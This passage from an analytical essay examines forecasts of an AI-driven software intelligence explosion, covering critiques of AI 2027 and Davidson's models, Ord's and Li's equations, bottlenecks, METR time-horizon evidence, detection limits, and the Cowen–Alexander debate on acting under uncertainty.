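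After RE-Bench, the method adds time for further gaps, such as handling larger programs. The forecasters estimated these times directly and had no data to check them against. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, expected this stage to take much longer and explains why in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objects that people tend to discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, although it concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

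The AI 2027 website also had a misleading graph, which showed METR's data with a curve rising towards March 2027. Two of the authors later shared new results that seemed to follow the curve, but it did not come from their model, and a separate bug had distorted it. The forecasters apologised and pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of their model, so the same results would have looked even better against the real forecast.

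titotal's broader charge was that the code, appendices and graphs made guesses look like rigorous research. The forecasters say they never claimed that kind of rigour, and the main website did call its task impossible. But the timelines forecast itself had no clear warning, and they have since added one that says it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A reader who assumed that the simulation had produced the date of the story would have been wrong.

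titotal concluded that people should look for plans that survive extreme uncertainty, and should not base their lives on "shoddy toy models". Lifland answered with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will arrive late, and avoiding the commitment amounts to assuming that it may arrive soon. He would rather have a flawed model plus intuition than intuition alone. The post *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's technical work but finds him much more confident about this philosophical conclusion than about dates.

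Lifland is right that the student cannot avoid choosing, but a model won't necessarily improve the choice, because a bad model can make people overconfident.

### The revised forecast and the record so far

titotal was not the only person to find mistakes. The forecasters also paid Peter Johnson $500, and they made some small fixes of their own. Together, the changes moved the simple method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters stress that 30% is still substantial, and it is. But corrections to a single model had moved its median by more than two years within months of publication, a large change for a forecast that had put the event about two years away.

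In December 2025 they replaced both methods. The new model starts its simulation in 2012, so that anyone can compare its results with what actually happened. It also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and it models skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Much of the delay comes from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated, the part of the old model that contained the bug.

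The scenario has matched events better than the critique might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, the 23 months between April 2025 and the scenario's superhuman coder in March 2027 would become about 35, and the coder would arrive around March 2028.

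The 65% combines very different results. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters said AI company revenue was ahead of the scenario. The score for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work, was only 17%, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting level. AI 2027 came out before a METR study found that AI tools slowed programmers down, and AI Futures Project now says its estimate for early 2025 was too high. Measuring from that estimate makes any progress since then look smaller.

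A poorly founded forecast can still come close to the truth, and AI 2027 was not far off about 2025. That is some evidence for its authors' judgement, since most people expected much less progress. But one year is too short to test the disputed curve. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, it reaches 95 minutes after a year with steady doubling and 115 minutes on the 10% curve. After three years, it reaches 64 hours with steady doubling and almost 10,000 hours on the 10% curve.

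### The dispute over Davidson's models

Tom Davidson, whose work inspired much of AI 2027's modelling, has faced similar criticism. One of his models forecast that AI would be able to do all human cognitive work by about 2040. It starts from how much computing is needed to train such an AI, and how much less is needed to train one that can do 20% of the work.

A critic found that raising the computing requirement for full automation could make the early stages of automation arrive sooner in the model. Suppose full automation needs 10^36 computing operations and 20% automation needs 10^32. In the model, 5% automation then needs about 4 × 10^30. If the requirement for full automation rises to 10^39 and the requirement for 20% stays the same, the requirement for 5% falls to about 3 × 10^29. In the model, investment surges once AI can do 6% of the work, so the surge begins about two and a half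 years earlier.

This result came from Davidson's formula, not from anything about AI. The formula spread the requirements along a single curve, so stretching one end also stretched the other. When the critic rewrote a few lines so that the early stages no longer depended on the last one, the effect disappeared. Giving the original inputs wider ranges would not have removed it, because the fault was in how the formula connected them.

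One reader thought that a later paper by Davidson, on how large a software intelligence explosion would be, contained far too much statistical detail for such thin evidence, and that people would overestimate how much was known. Davidson replied that the model itself was only about four lines long. He had picked a few important parameters, estimated each from as many angles as he could, and given each a range. He said the simulation made the consequences of his guesses easier to see and let other people substitute their own.

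His reply answers the charge of needless complexity, because running the same four lines thousands of times does not make them more complicated, and replacing them with an unexplained guess would only hide the assumptions. The method works less well when every way of making an estimate is a guess. The size of the explosion depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, and for part of that estimate Davidson asked people with relevant expertise for rough estimates of the possible gains. He accepted that this was a "massive remaining uncertainty" and added warnings to the paper. Reviewers had told him that an earlier draft had too many caveats, and he now thought he should have ignored that advice.

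Every forecast of an intelligence explosion shares this weakness with Davidson's, because it has to assume something about where the explosion stops, even if only that the limit is far away.

Mistakes in these models can also make a forecast too late. The AI 2027 forecasters say that some key parameters in Davidson's model for full automation were far off, and that correcting them moves the model's median from around 2040 to around 2030. Finding errors in a forecast is therefore a good reason to trust it less, but not by itself a reason to expect the event later.

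## Could the equation itself be wrong?

Tadepalli's simulation varied the inputs but not the equations, so it could not show what happens if AI research follows a different equation. Measuring how much a forecast depends on the choice of equation requires comparing different equations for the same feedback loop.

The standard model assumes that software that runs twice as efficiently is equivalent to twice as many researchers. A critic disputes this in the forum discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics that Tom Davidson wrote with a co-author. The critic accepts that a few copies of one talented researcher, whom the co-author calls Ava, would add to research output. But the critic thinks science depends on disagreement, and a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The co-author replies that the copies could retrain and develop their own ideas,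 while a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept weaker and weaker candidates.

Neither of them has a measurement, and a small departure from the assumption would matter. If ten doublings of efficiency produce only seven doublings of useful researchers, an r of 1.386 falls to an effective 0.97, which is too low for an explosion.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, the speed of progress is proportional to a power of software quality A, so any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord shows that this result comes from using a power and need not hold for other functions.

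He lets the speed of progress be any function f(A) that stays positive. To gain a small amount dA at speed f(A) takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the car's speed. Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity at t*. If the total is infinite, A eventually passes every level but is finite on every date.

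With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, reaching level A takes a time of 1 − 1/A. That never exceeds 1, so there is a singularity. With f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the time is the logarithm of A, which grows without limit. Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log A, where the time grows like the logarithm of a logarithm. That is extremely slow but also has no limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, if A starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year, it keeps squaring every year, to 16, 256, 65,536 and, by the end of year five, more than four billion.

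Progress might follow this equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because it avoids infinity. But raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to bring the singularity back, and growth could easily slow to an exponential or less if ideas get harder to find. Ord would have treated this case as a footnote if he had not had a second argument.

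An r above 1 in past data is evidence for an explosion but can't establish one, because whether the total time is finite depends on f(A) at levels that no AI has reached.

### The time around the loop

Ord's second argument starts from the fact that feedback takes time. An AI system finds a better way to train models, the company trains a new model, and only then can the new model start work on its successor. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time.

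If a loop never takes less than a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the loops must get shorter fast enough for their total time to be finite. Loops of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. But if the first loop takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops take two years in total, and A becomes infinite even if each loop raises it by only one unit.

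Doubling times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity. Suppose A squares once a year, as in the example above, and each squaring is one loop. The fifth loop contains 16 doublings, which take 23 days each on average, and the sixth contains 32. The generation time stays at a year, so A is still finite at every date.

The loops in Ord's examples take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to months for better training methods and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed. AI could greatly shorten the slower ones, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that their length could approach zero.

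He considers it plausible that growth will speed up while AI shortens the loop, then settle into a very fast exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. The standard equation could describe the first phase well and still be wrong about the later two.

### What a three-month delay does

Li and colleagues add a delay to the standard equation. The research workforce depends on software quality as it was D months ago, because an improvement helps only after deployment, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on software quality now:

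dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × A(t − D)^λ

They prove that this model has no singularity for any value of r and any fixed delay, however short. Over the next D months, the workforce depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite and makes finite progress. The same reasoning applies to each later period of D months. They also prove that a version where ideas arrive at random has no explosion.

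Growth can still be enormous. If the delay is three months and r is 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.37 months. At that rate, software that is a thousand times better than it was at the start becomes a million times better than at the start about six months later, and a trillion times better about six months after that.

The delay slows early progress considerably. With these values and no delay, progress would reach ten times its starting speed in 15 months. Solving the delayed equation numerically gives three to four years, depending on whether software was already improving before the start. By then, software would have improved at least a hundred-million-fold, instead of about 370-fold, so it would be much more likely to hit some limit first. In the standard model, r would have to fall from 1.386 to between 1.12 and 1.16 to postpone the tenfold speedup by as much.

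The theorem assumes that every improvement takes effect after the same fixed delay. It doesn't cover systems where some of the feedback is instantaneous, and a singularity becomes possible again if AI can shorten the delay towards zero.

The danger does not depend on a singularity either. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety researchers and public institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond.

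### The slowest task

Suppose a research project takes 50 days, 40 for writing code and 10 for running experiments. If AI writes the code ten times as fast, the project takes 14 days. If AI writes it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so it can never go more than five times as fast.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI and growth. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their work, AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas and bring about a singularity, but sectors that are hard to improve limit growth.

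Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. In their model of the economy, as in Tadepalli's model of research, tasks are imperfect substitutes for one another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

σ is again the ease of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti suppose that productivity becomes infinite in a third of the American economy, which is roughly half of everything now paid to labour. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With 0.5 it rises by half, with 0.75 it more than triples, and with 1 there is no limit to the rise.

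They then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in production and research. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have in American business generally, and annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

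Under the slower version, waiting is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Jones and Tonetti run it once with 3% of tasks permanently reserved for people and once with machines eventually doing every task. In the long run, growth falls to a low rate in the first case and explodes in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

I would not rely on the paper's dates, because the paper is preliminary and its record of which tasks machines took over comes from asking ChatGPT, a step it calls "heroic". The paper estimates that machines in the business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that lower bound falls to 0.1 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported.

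Bottlenecks can also support the case for explosive growth. Once AI writes code instantly, halving the time for experiments halves the length of the whole project, whereas at the start it would have saved only 10%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable because automating them removes the last bottlenecks. It reports that a scenario with full automation but no explosive growth is hard to construct, unless automation is spread over a very long time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which a singularity occurs despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, a condition much like Tadepalli's on capability returns.

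The disagreement is more about how quickly AI removes bottlenecks than about whether they exist. An economy also has far more kinds of task than an AI company does. Work in care homes and on building sites may slow the growth of national income for decades without slowing software research, although a shortage of chips for experiments would slow that research.

AI could be dangerous even if the economy grows slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. An attacker needs to break only one link in a chain, and an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could be enough for an attack on the financial system.

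### Thorstad's case against a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a stronger claim than most modellers make, and he considers it extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence.

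Much of his evidence concerns ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that chips are close to physical limits because their transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

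He also argues that large gains in hardware produce modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially.

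The standard model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. If r is 1.386, each doubling of software quality takes 65% more research than the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so if twice as many researchers do twice as much research, each doubling takes 18% less time. A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, makes this point in general terms. The transistor figures are even less relevant to a software intelligence explosion, because they concern hardware.

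Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long acceleration can last. Even if r were high today, we could infer little about its value after software has improved a millionfold. Ord lists several points where an explosion might stop, including the best possible neural network and the available training data, and some could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

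METR's time horizons, published in 2025 after Thorstad's paper, look like the measure he asked for. Tadepalli's central estimate is that they have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. Ord describes the growth as exponential or perhaps faster.

But whether progress looks linear or exponential often depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially. The same games can therefore fit both Thorstad's linear trend in chess and the exponential trend his opponents need.

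Time horizons have a similar problem. Ord compares them to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If an AI's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, it runs ten times as long on average before failing, but few people would call it ten times as intelligent. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task that METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

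Recent progress only partly answers Thorstad's challenge. It weakens his claim that performance improves slowly while computing power grows rapidly, but it does not show that general intelligence is growing exponentially. The progress also did not happen with fixed hardware, since Tadepalli's central estimate is that software accounts for less than half of the growth in time horizons.

Events in 2026 also suggest that bottlenecks remain. Li and colleagues report that, by mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisution were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's report also mentions that human steering is still needed. Neither running time nor the number of experiments measures how much faster research became.

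In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Many of the others, but by no means all, have proofs that a computer can check. When an AI can write hundreds of papers, much of the remaining work is checking and understanding the results.

None of this rules out a sharp acceleration that stops well short of the singularity Thorstad argues against. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly produce changes that matter for safety. Thorstad's paper gives good reasons to doubt the extreme version, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AI could compress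 ten years of progress into one.

### Errors in both directions

Delays and bottlenecks make the standard forecast too early. But the forecast could also be too late, because a model of efficiency leaves out gains in intelligence, so Ord regards such a model as something like a lower bound.

That bound holds only if the efficiency loop works as the equation assumes. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check. When a program can't check the answers, even unlimited computing power might not produce a system that outperforms people.

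Suppose a forecaster gets a 60% chance of an explosion from the standard model and gives the model a 50% chance of being right. If it is wrong, she thinks the chance could be anything from 10% to 80%. Her overall figure is then between 35% and 70%.

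## Can evidence settle the question before a decision is due?

A forecaster who puts the chance of an explosion between 35% and 70% may want to wait until better evidence narrows the range. How long that takes depends partly on a statistical limit, which would apply even if she saw every improvement in AI software as it happened.

### What an ideal observer could detect

Li and colleagues give an imaginary observer an easy version of the task. Improvements are all the same size and arrive at random moments, and she knows their average rate at the start. She also knows that either this rate stays constant, so software improves exponentially, or each improvement raises it by a known percentage, so growth is explosive. She decides once, after a set number of improvements. The question is how many she needs to see to be wrong at most 5% of the time, whichever case is true.

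The answer depends on ℓ, the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. If each one multiplies software quality by 1 + h, then ℓ = e × log(1 + h), where e is β(r − 1), as before. When ℓ is small, the number needed is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

with z = 1.645 for a 5% error level.

She can learn very little from a single waiting time, because random waits of this kind vary by as much as their average length. She can learn more from later waits, because by then the rates under the two possibilities are very different. The information in the k-th wait is roughly (kℓ)², which adds up to about ℓ²n³/3 over n waits. The square root of that total is the number of standard deviations between the results she should expect in the two cases. For a 5% error on each side, she needs 2 × 1.645, or 3.29, standard deviations, and solving for n gives the formula.

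Suppose each improvement is 10% and e is 0.39. Then ℓ is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, and the formula gives about 29 improvements. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 30. If software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, the 30th improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average, and the singularity after 17.0 months. By the 30th improvement, software is 17 times better than at the start, and improvements arrive three times as often.

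| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average months until then | Average months left | Pace by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 3 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11 times |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 90 times |

An observer learns the answer with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but with almost none left if it depends on a few breakthroughs.

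Explosions with weaker feedback take longer to detect but leave more time to respond. With 10% improvements and an r of 1.07, the formula gives about 90 improvements before detection, which take three and a half years and leave more than four years to respond. With an r of 1.89, about 17 improvements are enough, but they take almost six months and leave less than two months.

Even an observer who is certain that an explosion is under way cannot predict the date of the singularity precisely. Li and colleagues prove that, even when every parameter is known, uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement doubles software quality, the 90% range for the remaining time always runs from about half its average to 1.7 times its average. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity has to start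 while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In their example, doubling takes only 4.5 months at the outset, so even a government that starts then has only an 86% chance of finishing in time.

### Why real observers are slower

Nobody knows the starting rate as exactly as the imaginary observer does. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that estimating the rate from the same record takes about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that would delay the decision from month 11 to about month 14 of 17.

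A real observer doesn't know the size of the acceleration either. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every acceleration, however slight, so she has to choose the smallest one worth detecting. She also doesn't know when the acceleration began, and she would check repeatedly instead of once. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, which the 5% doesn't account for.

Equal proportional gains in an AI's time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Getting from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved at a steady rate would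 seem to speed up when its horizon entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when it left.

Finally, computing power keeps growing, so every real record of AI progress combines the effects of better software and more chips. An observer has to separate these effects before she can test anything.

However, the limit applies only to someone with nothing but a record of when improvements arrived. An investigator inside an AI company can also look at how staff spend their time, how much computing each experiment used and how unreleased models perform. This information could in principle reveal an acceleration sooner.

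### Time horizons in 2026

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of AI progress, but it has become less reliable for the most capable models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to locate that point, so the result depends more on the choice of curve. In one example from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), correcting a mistake in the analysis cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

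Changing the tasks had a larger effect. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR introduced a bigger task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's estimate to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6, or between one and two doublings, although the models had not changed. That is a large shift for a series that people examine for small changes in doubling time.

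METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. That counts against horizons already growing hyperbolically by then, but it doesn't cover the period afterwards, when companies began to use AI heavily in their own research.

The results also depend on the kind of work. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, covers the skills that matter most for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added much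 longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model's ability to choose what to research is hard to test because there is no quick way to check whether it chose well. It is also one of the abilities most likely to determine whether AI can run the whole AI research loop. METR's new tasks are therefore a better guide to an explosion than another doubling of the coding horizon would be, even though their results are less tidy.

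Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while real work is messier. However, the record covers only four months at one company, and Naam makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail.

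### Is AI research itself speeding up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen at a steady pace since 2024. METR found an acceleration when it examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the benchmark index that Anthropic itself uses, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

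Much of the difference comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend once internal models are included. Public evidence therefore lags behind what a company knows for as long as the company holds its models back from release.

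Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

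Anthropic also reported in September that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. If AI did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of METR's estimated speed-up would then have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%, which fits what the staff told METR about how they work. The 26% is hard for outsiders to check. Tadepalli explains that it is based on 378 task categories, weighted by staff time, but that Anthropic published only the totals, without the list or the individual ratings.

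METR's result is the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it has serious weaknesses. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

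The pace of progress can double even if the feedback parameter, r, is 1 or lower. In the standard equation with r at 0.5, for example, software eventually improves twice as fast if AI assistance makes the effective workforce grow twice as fast. The leading companies also keep adding staff and chips.

METR's finding therefore does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who judged the loop to be getting stronger but not yet self-sustaining. Tadepalli describes their approach as measuring how strongly progress responds to its inputs overall, without first modelling the separate tasks of research. It needs fewer assumptions than his method but makes less use of historical data. The figures that Anthropic redacted would help with both methods.

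### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasters still disagree, which suggests that the evidence is not decisive. According to Naam, the leaders of the AI Futures Project still project a singularity fairly soon. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050, assuming that such AI arrives this century.

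Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, cites a large survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But much of the disagreement remains when the definition is fixed. According to the report, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

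Expert forecasts have also changed quickly. The 2047 median was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before, and the median for full automation was 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues see the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, including prediction markets and models based on computing power. The signal may be weaker than they suggest, because survey respondents and market bettors have all seen the same new AI models.

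No one can yet score these forecasts, because their dates are decades away. The few AI forecasts that have come due concern smaller questions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and Zvi says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors are all underestimates, which should make us suspicious of very late forecasts.

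How accurate AI 2027 has been so far depends on the measure. Zvi puts the speed-up METR found several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the length of real-world tasks AI can complete is far behind it and falling further behind. Both could be right, because AI can help researchers a great deal before it can complete long projects alone. Neither measure settles whether the forecast is right, and neither shows what happens when AI does all the research.

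### What another year could show

In Tadepalli's simulation, learning the exact growth rate of METR's time horizon, the trend people watch most closely, would remove almost none of the uncertainty about an explosion, because the range for that rate is already fairly narrow and efficiency is usually the tighter constraint. Learning the growth rate of research labour would remove 11%, but the growth rate of efficiency matters far more.

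AI companies could measure the efficiency returns within a year by recording how much computing their best models use to reach a fixed standard on a fixed set of tasks, and repeating the test every few months. If research labour grows at Tadepalli's central rate, the returns are above 1 when the computing needed halves in less than about ten months. Even rough figures from the leading companies would improve on today's estimate, which is based on public prices.

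Tadepalli's ranking of measurements leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If computing power is the bottleneck, it may be more useful to learn how much research slows down when teams have fewer chips. A company could find out by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, then comparing what they achieve. These effects are hard to separate using past trends because staff, chips and AI assistance all grew together. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of r are among the most widely used, call for experiments in their 2025 article "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments".

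Another year would also help to show whether the doubling at Anthropic was a single step, in which case the pace would stay at 1.9 times its old level. A second rise by the same factor would bring it to 3.6 times. With a proportional margin of error, the new interval would run from about 2.8 to 5.3 and barely touch the current one of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR would need the same access again, and a test still hard enough to measure the new models. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and in the worked case above a year is most of the run.

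Even the most careful measurement will leave some things unknown, especially the value of r under full automation and the point at which software stops improving. In the standard model's 17-month example, evidence about r at a thousand times today's software quality would arrive about five weeks before the singularity.

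## Is ignorance a reason to go ahead, and must one put a number on it?

Decisive evidence about r might arrive only weeks before a singularity, so companies and governments may have to choose while they still know very little. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that society should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee the results. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had mistaken uncertainty for safety. Their exchange also raised the question of whether someone who knows so little should state a probability at all.

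### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen writes that almost all Americans alive today have lived in an unusual period of relative safety at home and no truly radical technological change. He expects AI to end it. When printing began, no one had any real idea what it would bring, and he thinks no one can predict the effects of AI any better. The press helped bring about the scientific revolution and perhaps the wars of religion, but he would choose to have it again "in a heartbeat".

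He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He warns that arguing at length about the future creates an illusion of predictability and makes people gloomier, because destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society holds together.

None of this yet shows that we should go ahead. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground. In his view, American dominance is under strain and radical change is coming anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" option. If we face radical uncertainty whatever we do, he argues, we should at least get some benefits from it, such as cheaper intelligence, help with other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He supports work on alignment,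 which means getting AI to do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander answered Cowen's post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea how things will go, they will go well. Alexander tried three ways of turning the post into a better argument.

One argument relies on base rates. It holds that hardly anything threatens to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate of the risk very low. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Such an event has no base rate, but few people would find that reassuring. For AI, the base rate depends on which past events we compare it to. None of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. But Alexander also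 counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its predecessor, and says the predecessor died out each time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives about a 1% chance of human extinction using the inventions and 93% using the species.

Neither count is good evidence. A species can disappear by evolving into its successor, without anyone wiping it out. And anyone alive to look back at past inventions will find that none of them killed everyone. But Alexander needs only the weaker point that someone who appeals to a base rate has to defend the comparison.

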